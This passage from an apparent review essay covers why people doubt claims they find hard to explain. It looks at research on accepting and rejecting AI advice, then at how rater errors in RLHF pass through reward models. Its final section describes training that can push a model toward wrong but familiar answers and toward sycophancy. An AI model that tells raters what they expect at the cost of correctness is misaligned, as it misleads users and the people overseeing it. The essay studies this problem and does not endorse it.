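Asking for ten thoughts lowered the estimate sharply both times. The students managed about seven in the first experiment and nine in the second, where the median difficulty rating was 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for listing two. But asking for two thoughts did not reliably raise the estimate above that of any group that listed nothing. The companion paper therefore supports only the half of Munnich and Ranney's retelling in which difficulty lowers belief.

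### Doubts about the data

Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after questions about his work. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) reports that an eighth paper, on feelings of ease in judgements of the past, was retracted because its data were invalid. In *Retraction of "Construing Collective Concerns"*, about another of the eight, Sanna wrote that he alone was responsible. The two papers on the Gurkha war were not among the eight, but they use much the same method as the eighth paper.

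*Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack on the blog Replication Index, examines nine results from six of Sanna's papers, including both of these. All nine effects were larger than one standard deviation, which is unusual for experiments of this kind. In the companion paper, the gap between two thoughts and ten is about 1.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.1 in the second. Schimmack takes 0.4 as a more typical size. If that were the true effect, an experiment with groups of about 20 would give a statistically significant result only about one time in five, and both experiments would do so about one time in twenty.

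Schimmack found no credible replications of these studies in the published literature he examined. He asked Norbert Schwarz, Sanna's co-author, whether the results would hold up. Schwarz replied that he had no reason to expect the patterns to fail, because they agreed with many earlier studies, and that effect sizes vary with the topic and participants. This reasonably defends the direction of the effect, but it does not explain why Sanna's effects were so consistently large. Cognition and Culture's *The face of the thinker* (2006) points out that the brow experiment also lacked a group who moved their brows in some other way, such as raising them, so the effect might not be specific to frowning.

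Other researchers have compared the effects of listing few and many thoughts on other topics. In a meta-analysis of these experiments, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) found a moderate average effect, along with signs that journals had favoured positive results. They traced only about a third to a half of the effect to the feeling of ease. The quality of the reasons may explain the rest, since a person's tenth reason is likely to be worse than their second, and a list that ends with weak reasons may be unconvincing however it felt to write. The meta-analysis gives the general effect more support than the Gurkha results have, though Schimmack also cites failures to replicate it in larger samples. Foster and Keane's finding that three explanations made some events more surprising than one did fits the same pattern, but they measured surprise, not belief.

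### Noticing the difficulty and deciding what caused it

People can misjudge how hard something is. In *How Difficult Was It?*, a study of insight problems, participants who failed to solve a problem saw the solution and then judged the problem's difficulty. If the solution gave them an "Aha!" feeling, they were less likely to call the problem difficult, even when the proportion of people who could solve it was the same. A judge may therefore underestimate how hard an answer is after seeing a neat explanation. Conversely, a clumsy explanation might make a simple answer seem deep or dubious.

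Difficulty can lower belief in a claim only if the judge blames the claim for it. In the best-known test of this, published in 1991, Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had been assertive. People who had to recall 12 rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that such occasions were rare. The result reversed when the researchers played music and led people to blame it for the difficulty. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) explain that these people relied instead on how much they had recalled, so those who had recalled 12 occasions rated themselves as more assertive.

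People's beliefs about their own minds also affect how they interpret difficulty. Winkielman and Schwarz (2001), in *How Pleasant Was Your Childhood?*, had people recall 4 or 12 childhood events and then led them to believe that either pleasant or unpleasant periods fade from memory. Among people who had struggled to recall 12, those who thought unpleasant periods fade rated their childhoods as less pleasant than those who thought pleasant periods fade. They could interpret their difficulty as a sign of a bad childhood they had forgotten, while the others could interpret it as a sign of a good one.

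These experiments concern people's judgements about their own lives. The closest match to a judge faced with an unfamiliar answer is Sanna and Schwarz's *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), which asked people to list 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 made the actual result seem more inevitable, but the effect tended to reverse when people blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge. The four-step account predicts this pattern, but the finding needs independent confirmation because of Sanna's involvement.

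In his correspondence with Schimmack, Schwarz mentioned an unpublished result that may help to show when judges blame themselves or the task. If a task was too obviously difficult, people recognised this and drew no conclusion about themselves. Similarly, a layperson shown a page of algebraic topology may decide that it is beyond them and suspend judgement. If so, judges would be more likely to wrongly reject an answer that looks simple, because they expect to be able to explain it. The Monty Hall problem has three doors and uses only fractions, so a reader who couldn't see why switching helps had little reason to suspect that the fault was theirs.

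### Difficulty of explaining and difficulty of reading

Fluency, the felt ease of reading, recalling or thinking about something, also affects whether people believe a statement. It is easy to confuse with ease of explaining. *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making* (Schwarz, 2004) distinguishes the ease of producing thoughts, such as reasons for a Gurkha victory, from the fluency with which a person takes in new information, such as a sentence in faint print.

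In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, and the others at about the rate of chance. The colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, and most people could not have explained the Osorno statement in either colour.

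Similar effects occur with sound. In a 2021 study summarised by the University of Southern California's Dornsife College, Bild and colleagues varied the audio quality of witnesses' evidence. When the sound was poor, people gave the evidence less weight in deciding whether the defendant was guilty.

A claim can be easy to read but hard to explain, or the reverse. Vos Savant's answer to the Monty Hall problem, "Switching wins with probability 2/3", is short and uses ordinary words. Repeating it makes it more fluent but no easier to explain. A faint photocopy of a simple, valid proof is hard to read, but the argument is easy to explain once the reader has made out the words. Better typesetting would make the proof easier to read, but it would not help anyone see why switching wins. Experiments on print and sound show that people can mistake the source of a feeling of difficulty, but they do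 not measure what happens when the reasoning itself is difficult.

Unkelbach's *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) suggests that people learn from experience what fluency, the ease of processing a statement, indicates about its truth. Ordinarily, fluent statements may be true more often than not, partly because people hear true statements repeatedly. Unkelbach gave participants a training phase that reversed this relation, so that statements in hard-to-read colours tended to be true. Afterwards, participants judged fluent statements true less often than disfluent ones. Those who had learned to distrust statements in easily read colours also distrusted statements they had seen before. If difficulty of explaining works the same way, judges who often meet correct answers they cannot explain might stop counting that difficulty against an answer. However, they would need to find out which answers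 were correct, as Unkelbach's participants did during training.

### Anomalies and truths that are hard to grasp

Munnich and Ranney describe several ways people may respond to surprising information, including revising their beliefs, which is often the right response. In one of their studies, 95 eighth-grade students estimated statistics on subjects such as immigration and athletes' salaries and then saw the true values. Both 8 days and 12 weeks later, the students' memories of the figures and their opinions about what the figures should be had shifted towards the true values. After 8 days, the more surprising they had found a figure, the more accurately they remembered it. Surprise evidently does not have to make people reject information, but the researchers presented these figures as correct, so the students did not have to decide whether to believe them.

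Munnich and Ranney describe two ways people leave their beliefs unchanged when the truth of information is in doubt. In the first, the information is a fluke, a misunderstanding or a deception, and the person is right to set it aside as an anomaly. In the second, the information is true and would have improved the person's understanding, but the person rejects it because it is hard to make sense of.

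A report of a cold fusion reactor in a garage and a correct but baffling proof can leave a reader feeling the same way, surprised and without an explanation. Munnich and Ranney explain the tradeoff using ECHO, the network model described earlier. Giving less weight to propositions that nothing else in the network supports stops one strange report from overturning well-founded beliefs, but it also causes the network to reject true propositions that have no support yet. In signal detection terms, this raises the threshold for accepting claims the judge cannot explain, without making the judge better at telling true claims from false ones.

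People who reject a claim quickly also lose the chance to learn that they were wrong to reject it. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke (2026), in *Explaining away the impossible*, asked people to judge whether sentences were plausible. Some sentences had unexpected but sensible endings, such as one about a man who liked to cycle to work in the rain. Others made no sense, such as one about a man who wrote his thoughts down in his bike. People spent longer on the sensible sentences and remembered their endings better. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke suggest that participants knew nonsense would appear and quickly discarded it as uninformative.

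Haeuser and Kray had earlier found the opposite, that people read implausible endings more slowly and remembered them better. Their participants were reading for comprehension and did not have to judge plausibility. The two results suggest that asking people to judge plausibility may encourage them to drop strange material early. They don't show that people would treat a difficult truth the same way, since further thought would not have made sense of the bike.

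### Is the inference reasonable?

A judge's failure to explain a claim is evidence against it if the judge could probably have explained it had it been true. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment that used the sentences "Frank has a broken leg. He calls the plumber." Adults know enough about broken legs and plumbers to suspect a mistake in the text when they cannot see why Frank would do this. People also meet far more claims than they can check, and those that clash with what they know are often false. A judge who ignored such clashes would have to take crank proofs as seriously as textbooks. Munnich and Ranney accept that connecting difficulty with implausibility is useful in some cases, and advise teachers to set tasks hard enough to prompt careful thought but not so hard that the material seems implausible.

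Experiments in which the difficulty has an irrelevant cause suggest that judging hard-to-explain claims less plausible is a bias. A researcher's request for ten reasons instead of two provides no new information about a war. Yet in Munnich and Ranney's account of the first Gurkha experiment, people asked for ten reasons why the British would win thought a British victory less likely than people asked for two, and the same happened with reasons for a Gurkha victory. The two changes cannot both be right, since making one side less likely to win should make the other more likely. Ten reasons would be hard to find for either outcome, so the difficulty favours neither. If the data are sound, this is a clear error. The misattribution experiments also suggest a bias, because people discounted their difficulty when they could blame it on music, but not otherwise.

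A shortcut that usually works will fail in an experiment where the researcher secretly breaks the link between difficulty and falsehood, just as Unkelbach's participants would have misjudged ordinary statements after their training. This is a good defense of the shortcut for everyday claims but a weaker one for technical answers, where the link may be missing without anyone having broken it. A novice will find most true statements in advanced mathematics as hard to explain as most false ones. How much difficulty should count against an answer depends on how much more often it accompanies false answers than true ones for that particular judge, and people cannot sense this directly.

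### Whether expertise helps

Experts can explain more of what they meet, so they should less often judge something implausible because they can't explain it. They may also be better at recognising an anomaly. Munnich and Ranney describe a study by Dawson and colleagues in which physicians learned a patient's diagnosis and estimated how likely they would have been to reach it. Both experienced and inexperienced physicians overestimated their chances, except that the experienced ones recognised that they would probably have missed a rare disease. Munnich and Ranney suggest that this awareness might also keep experts from changing their beliefs too much because of a single odd case.

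But expertise also gives people a reason to doubt a claim they cannot explain. An expert who cannot explain an answer in their own field can reasonably think they would have understood it if it were true. This inference is usually sound, but it fails when a correct answer goes beyond what the expert knows. If vos Savant's tally is a guide, the mathematicians who wrote to her were more likely than the general public to accept her answer, but those who rejected it had their qualifications as a reason to trust their own judgement.

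In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested how experts respond to unfamiliar ideas by running a grant competition at a leading American university. They randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 expert reviewers, each of whom scored 15, for a total of 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject keywords had not appeared together in earlier published research. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own areas of expertise.

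The random assignment rules out the possibility that novel proposals went to harsher reviewers, but it does not show that the reviewers were wrong. A combination of keywords may be new because other scientists considered it and saw that it would not work, and reviewers may be stricter near their own field because they can see more flaws. A proposal is also a plan, so it is not true or false the way an answer is. To count false rejections, someone would have had to fund proposals regardless of their scores and see which succeeded. The researchers also did not measure how hard the reviewers found the proposals to explain, so the low scores could reflect doubts about cost or feasibility.

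The results count against the idea that expertise removes the penalty for unfamiliar work, since all the reviewers were experts and novel proposals still scored lower. Reviewers also scored proposals near their own field more strictly, but this is harder to interpret. They may have been better than more distant reviewers at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, or they may only have had a higher threshold for accepting any proposal.

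## When people accept and reject answers from AI

In studies of AI advice, unlike in the grant competition, researchers can usually count false rejections because they know the correct answer to each question. Some of these studies find that people ignore good AI advice, while others find that people accept bad advice too readily. Much of the disagreement comes from whether people already have their own answer when they see the AI's.

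### Two ways to use advice badly

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. In every task people chose between two answers, sometimes seeing an AI's answer and sometimes not.

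Berger and colleagues apply signal detection theory to the decision to take advice. The hit rate H is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they had disagreed with it and it is correct. The false-alarm rate F is how often they switch when it is wrong. These rates give d′ and c by the usual formulas, which separates two faults: failing to tell good advice from bad (a low d′) and taking too little of either (a high c). If P is the person's accuracy alone and A is the AI's accuracy, then accuracy with advice is

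P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − F) + (1 − P) × A × H

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right from the start. In the second, the person is right and rejects bad advice, and in the third, the person is wrong and accepts good advice. The model assumes that people keep any answer the AI confirms, and that people and the AI make their errors independently.

Across the ten datasets, the AI was correct 77% of the time. Berger and colleagues also report how often people's own answers differed from the AI's, and the other two figures can be calculated by subtraction.

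| Out of 100 cases | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own answer agrees with the AI's | 56 | 10 |
| Person's own answer differs | 21 | 13 |

When they disagreed with the AI, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. That makes d′ about 0.43 and c about 0.63, so on average people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also strict about accepting any. (These are rough figures, because they come from averages over very different tasks.)

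When people's own answers differed from the AI's, they rejected 66% of its correct answers and accepted 20% of its wrong ones. In another 10 cases out of 100, the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, whose answer then confirmed it. With agreements included, people ended up with the AI's answer in about 55% of the cases where it was wrong, and with a different answer in about 18% of the cases where it was right. The same data can therefore support a complaint about under-reliance if one counts only disagreements, or about over-reliance if one also counts agreements.

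On these averages, strictness lowers accuracy about as much as poor discrimination does, although Berger and colleagues mainly blame poor discrimination in their summary. People got roughly 73.5% of cases right with advice. The AI was right in 21 of the 34 disagreements, so the best threshold for a judge with a d′ of 0.43 would be about −1.1, which would raise accuracy to 77.5%. To reach 77% without becoming less strict, people would need a d′ of about 1.05, more than twice what they had. But a judge with the lower threshold would hardly be checking the AI, since they would accept 82% of the wrong answers they had disagreed with.

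Which of the two faults matters more depends on the task. In the hotel-review dataset, the AI was 87% accurate and unaided people were 51% accurate, so people only needed to take more of its advice. In a dataset of book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%. Their threshold for accepting advice was already close to neutral, so only being much better at telling good advice from bad would have helped.

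### Keeping human and AI judgements apart

Berger and colleagues propose a different arrangement, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person answers without seeing the AI's answer. If the two agree, that answer stands, and if they differ, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing people who had already answered the same question unaided.

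| Task | People | AI accuracy | Gain over AI advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 80 | 87% | 6.7 |
| Rearrest | 271 | 67% | 5.8 |
| Skin cancer (Vodrahalli) | 20 | 83% | 4.7 |
| Deepfake videos | 304 | 78% | 4.6 |
| Skin cancer (Chanda) | 109 | 80% | 3.3 |
| News headlines | 241 | 52% | 3.0 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 10 | 79% | 2.2 |
| Tone of book reviews | 91 | 84% | 2.2 |
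| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 11 | 79% | 1.1 |
| Tone of beer reviews | 92 | 84% | 0.3 |

The tree came out ahead in all ten datasets, and by 4.45 points when Berger and colleagues pooled them. But its lead is not clear in four of them (headlines, beer reviews, non-expert colonoscopy and the smaller skin-cancer set), where the 95% interval includes zero.

The gain comes from rejecting fewer correct answers. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its advice directly. But when the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people, probably because cases that fool an AI often fool people too. The tree does better overall because the AI was usually right. It also uses a second person in a fifth to a half of cases, so some of the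 benefit may come from the extra opinion rather than from keeping the judgements independent.

The tree helps with false rejection only when a fair number of people can solve the problem themselves. Suppose an AI says that switching wins the Monty Hall game with probability 2/3. The first person and the tie-breaker will probably both say 1/2, so the tree will reject the correct answer.

### When the judge has no answer yet

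People behave very differently if they see the AI's answer before committing to their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

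In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. A replication found 44% and 3%. The next three experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. The table gives the figure without AI first, then with it. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

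| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 55% → 89% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 46% → 81% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 40% → 87% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 32% → 76% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 34% → 79% |

Showing the AI's answer automatically, as experiment 4 did, made little difference. Having money at stake helped somewhat. In experiment 2, for example, people with money at stake answered more questions correctly and asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for people with no money at stake. In the same experiment, confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when AI was available and no money was at stake.

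The share of correct answers fell in every condition, and by more than half when no money was at stake, so the AI must have led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. This is false acceptance on a large scale. But the experiments included almost no correct advice, so we can't calculate a hit rate or tell whether these people would have accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones.

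Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who relied on the advice were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. That seems too strong, because participants did not know that the questions were traps. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to assistants like these could reasonably expect a good answer. The participants' mistake was to expect the usual accuracy on questions of this kind, and nothing in the task warned them that it would be lower.

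Answering first does not always protect people from wrong AI answers, however. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) first had people answer 30 two-option questions in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. A separate group had got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, with an average confidence of 64%. This suggests that many of the questions have a tempting wrong answer, like the Monty Hall problem. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI for up to five minutes each. When they got no feedback on who was right, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had been right every time persuaded them 38% of the time. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

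Most of the advice in Berger and colleagues' datasets was only a verdict or a probability, whereas the AI in Jones and colleagues' study gave arguments for its answers. This may be why people using that AI gave up their own answers more readily, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

### When the AI sometimes withholds advice

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied only correct advice. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants made a choice, usually saw advice from an AI that always recommended a good option, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

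The AI advised one group on every decision. For the other group, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the middle of the session, and participants knew from the start that it would advise selectively. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
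|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as expert (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Selective advice made people who rated themselves as experts more willing to switch. Everyone else became slightly less willing, but that drop could be due to chance. The effect did not vary with the accuracy of people's first choices, so it seems to depend on how competent people feel rather than how competent they are.

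Refusing to switch was a false rejection only when the participant had picked a bad option, because some participants had already picked the other good one. Among self-rated experts who had picked a bad option, acceptance of advice fell from 57% early on to 41% later for those who always received it, and rose from 61% to 67% for those with the selective AI. The later gap of 26 points is statistically reliable but comes from a small sample, and the decline among those who always received advice is not reliable by itself.

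Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts tire of weighing up one recommendation after another. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort with the selective AI (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), but in the researchers' own analysis this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points by which acceptance rose. The design also can't show whether selective advice helps people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. The AI was never wrong, so acceptance would also have risen if people had simply become more lenient.

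### How confident the AI sounds

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that people accept an AI's answer less readily when the AI appears more certain. In the study, 373 people each read ten written statements about personal experiences, such as having surgery or causing a car accident. Half of the statements were true and half contained lies. Each was shown with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. Some participants were told that the detector was 89% accurate, and others 54%.

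People's ratings were on average 19.4 points closer to the truthful end than the detector's after a verdict of "lie", and 5.3 points closer to the lying end after a verdict of "true". The gap after "lie" verdicts was larger when the detector was more confident.

Part of this growth is built into the measure. Someone who ignored the detector and rated every statement at zero would be 5 points away from a verdict of −5 and 45 points away from a verdict of −45, so they would seem to resist the detector more when it was more confident. The word "reject" in the title also overstates the result. The detector's accusations averaged about −25, so people's ratings after an accusation averaged about −5, still slightly on the "lie" side.

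The difference between the two verdicts is harder to dismiss. After a verdict of "true", the size of people's deviations did not change reliably with the detector's confidence, so they seem to have resisted accusations in particular. Their adjustments made their judgements worse. If people had copied the 89% detector, a true statement would have received a higher rating than a false one about 90% of the time, compared with 76% after their adjustments.

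Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies. People who thought they could beat the detector deviated further from it (the correlation was 0.34). But the main results stayed the same after the researchers accounted for such beliefs, and overconfidence doesn't explain why people resisted accusations more than acquittals. The researchers also suggest that people generally assume others are honest, and may hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation does harm. This explanation fits better, and the assumption of honesty seems the more likely reason here because the ratings had no consequences for anybody.

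Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation, because the stories were about ordinary events and "lie" was one of only two possible verdicts. But people who assume others are honest will find "lie" the less expected verdict, so the study can't fully separate reluctance to accuse from resistance to an unexpected answer. Repeating the study where people expect most statements to be lies would help. If they then resisted confident verdicts of "true", the unexpectedness of the verdict would matter more than the accusation.

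Other evidence on confidence points the other way. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high. Loconte and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people trusted more confident systems more, so for now their own result is best read as a finding about accusations.

### What accuracy the judge expects

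A detector that is 54% accurate on a two-way choice is barely better than chance, so a sensible judge would almost ignore it. Loconte and colleagues' participants still treated it much like the 89% detector, deviating from its accusations by 21.8 points on average, compared with 17.0 for the better one. Telling people the accuracy made them rely less on the weaker detector, but they still relied on it far too much.

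The same information had a larger effect in the hotel-review data. There, the confirmation tree beat plain AI advice by 6.7 points but lost by 6.0 points to advice that came with a statement of the AI's accuracy, so the statement added about 13 points. People had little reason to trust their own judgement on this task, so they benefited from a lower threshold.

An AI's track record affects people only if they can see it. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the records made no reliable difference. People tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start, and less only after seeing it fail. A person judging answers that nobody can easily check would rarely see such failures.

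### Whether an explanation is shown

In Berger and colleagues' data, explanations did little to help people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones. Four of the datasets included conditions in which people saw an explanation, 16 in total, with over 50,000 further judgements. Neither d′ nor c changed in a consistent direction. Dermatologists who saw the AI's reasons for a skin-cancer diagnosis were no more accurate than when they saw the diagnosis alone. But many of the other explanations were highlighted words or heat maps showing which parts of a text influenced the AI. These would not help anyone see why an unfamiliar answer is correct.

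An AI can give reasons for its answer when it talks with people. Jones and colleagues found that such conversations persuaded people much more than a bare hint such as "the correct answer is A", whether the AI's position was true or false. In conversation, true positions were more persuasive than false ones only when participants had been very confident in their first answer. Correct hints were no more persuasive than incorrect ones. This suggests that reasons mostly make people more willing to accept an answer and only sometimes help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

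In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people scored chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong but well-written answers as credible. The tasks and the scoring forms both changed between rounds, so it is unclear what caused this change.

### Familiarity with correctness held fixed

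None of these studies varies how familiar an answer is while keeping its correctness the same. The fact-checking study comes closest. Its participants had no previous knowledge of 58% of the claims, and whether they knew a claim beforehand made no reliable difference to how often they agreed with the AI. But the researchers did not control which claims participants already knew, so the familiar claims may also have been easier or more often true. Knowing a claim is also different from finding the AI's verdict on it unexpected.

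Marcoccia and colleagues report that their effect held for both well-known and obscure films. Nearly all the advice in their study was wrong, so correctness barely varied. But each film came with a different question, and someone who knows a film may still find an answer about it unfamiliar. Wolczynski and colleagues used only correct advice and varied whether it appeared, but not how unfamiliar it was.

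People do not reject AI answers merely because they know nothing about the subject. On the film questions, they accepted answers they had no way of assessing, and felt confident about them. False rejection is most common when the judge has already settled on a different answer, as most of vos Savant's critics had settled on 1/2. The main obstacle to accepting a correct answer therefore seems to be conflict with an existing belief, not unfamiliarity alone. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from comparing studies with different tasks, participants and AI systems.

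Almost no research has tested how the difficulty of explaining an answer affects whether people accept it. A judge may not know the colour of a football shirt, but the answer needs no explanation, and neither does a verdict that a hotel review is fake. Of the questions used in the studies covered here, only Jones and colleagues' physics and probability questions often have correct answers that are hard to understand. Future research could start with these, for instance by comparing questions whose correct answers seem equally improbable but are not equally hard to explain.

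## How judges' errors enter the training of AI

A rater who wrongly rejects an AI's answer during training can change the answers the model gives all its users, whereas a user who makes the same mistake usually harms only their own decision. The harm from a rater's mistake depends on how many other raters make it and which answer they prefer instead.

### From a rating to a changed model

Raters usually compare two answers to the same question. The developer fits the reward model's score for each answer, r, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other. The most common formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

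P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If 80% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If they split evenly, the gap is zero.

The model being trained is called the policy, and it gives each possible answer y a probability. When developers train it to score higher, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, since a policy that chased reward alone could drift towards strange answers that happen to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the best policy under this trade-off:

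π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities must still be rescaled to add up to 1. The number β sets the size of the penalty, and a smaller β gives the reward more influence. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this number.) Real training only approximates the formula. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects the trained policy only through π₀ and through r, to the extent that the raters' judgements reflect it.

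### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

If raters press the wrong button at the same rate e for every answer, the gap between any two answers' acceptance rates is multiplied by 1 − 2e. When e is 10%, the gap shrinks by 20%, but the answer that raters prefer still has the higher acceptance rate. The developer can compensate for the smaller gap by lowering β.

Small samples add another kind of random error, which more raters will reduce. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of picking the correct answer, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. If most people share a misconception and each rater has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding raters makes it even less likely to be right. If raters split as the public's letters to vos Savant did, with 92% against her, the Bradley–Terry model would score the wrong answer, 1/2, about 2.4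 points above the correct answer, 2/3, and more ratings would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

Agreement among raters is weak evidence that they are right. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) warns that raters may all agree and all be mistaken. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that biases in human feedback are hard to measure when that feedback is the only source of reward.

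Even random guessing can produce a shared error. If raters guess on unfamiliar answers they cannot follow, accepting half of them, but accept 70% of familiar ones, their ratings will favour familiar answers overall. Some rating schemes may encourage guessing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that raters short of time may rely on superficial features, and that a form with no "cannot judge" option hides their uncertainty. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will probably learn errors that push in one direction, cluster on certain kinds of prompt and recur across raters.

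A reward model scores even answers that nobody has rated, so an error can spread from the rated answers to others that resemble them. The model can also pick up errors that the raters did not make. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features such as wordiness had an average correlation of 0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models, but −0.12 with people's preferences.

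### When the training signal reverses

False rejections alone do not teach a model the wrong answer. For that, raters have to accept some wrong answer more often than the correct one. If the reward is simply the share of raters who accept an answer, the signal reverses when

F(familiar) > H(unfamiliar)

where F(familiar) is how often raters accept the wrong but familiar answer, and H(unfamiliar) is how often they accept the correct but unfamiliar one. The invented judge in the first section accepted 60% of correct unfamiliar answers and only 30% of wrong familiar ones, so training on those judgements would still push a model in the right direction.

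The definitions of d′ and c show what kind of judge would reverse the signal. Rearranging them gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, so the condition becomes

c(unfamiliar) − c(familiar) > ½[d′(unfamiliar) + d′(familiar)]

The training signal reverses, favouring wrong familiar answers over correct unfamiliar ones, when the judge's extra strictness towards unfamiliar answers exceeds their average discrimination (d′). For the invented judge, the extra strictness is 1.03 and the average d′ is 1.81, so the signal holds. If the questions get harder and d′ falls to 0.8 for both kinds of answer, while both thresholds stay the same, the judge accepts 49% of wrong familiar answers and 40% of correct unfamiliar ones. The signal then reverses even though the judge is no stricter than before.

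If raters lost skill, the effect would be the same as if the questions got harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them, and that training on the resulting feedback could reinforce the problem. This is a position paper, and its claim about training is more speculative than its claim about weakened abilities.

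Even a small reversal can have a large effect. Suppose raters accept a wrong familiar answer 55% of the time and the correct unfamiliar answer 45% of the time, the starting policy gives each answer half the time, and β is 0.05. Before rescaling, the two weights are

Wrong: 0.5 × exp(0.55/0.05) = 0.5 × e¹¹

Correct: 0.5 × exp(0.45/0.05) = 0.5 × e⁹

The wrong answer's weight is e², or about 7.39, times the other answer's. After training, the model therefore gives the wrong answer with probability 7.39/8.39, or about 88%, even though the raters were almost evenly divided. The table shows how this probability depends on β and on the starting policy.

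| Wrong answer before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 | After, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% | 60% |

A model that is already confident of the correct answer mostly keeps giving it unless β is very small. Training also amplifies raters' preference for correct answers. If raters accepted the correct answer 55% of the time and the wrong one 45%, by the same arithmetic the trained model would be right 88% of the time.

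Training can also favor a familiar answer over an unfamiliar one that is just as correct. The invented judge accepted 90% of correct familiar answers and 60% of correct unfamiliar ones. With β at 0.05 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model would give the unfamiliar answer about once in 400 attempts. An accuracy test would not detect this change, because both answers are correct. The change might matter later, on a problem that only the unfamiliar method can solve.

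### Evidence that rewards favour the expected answer

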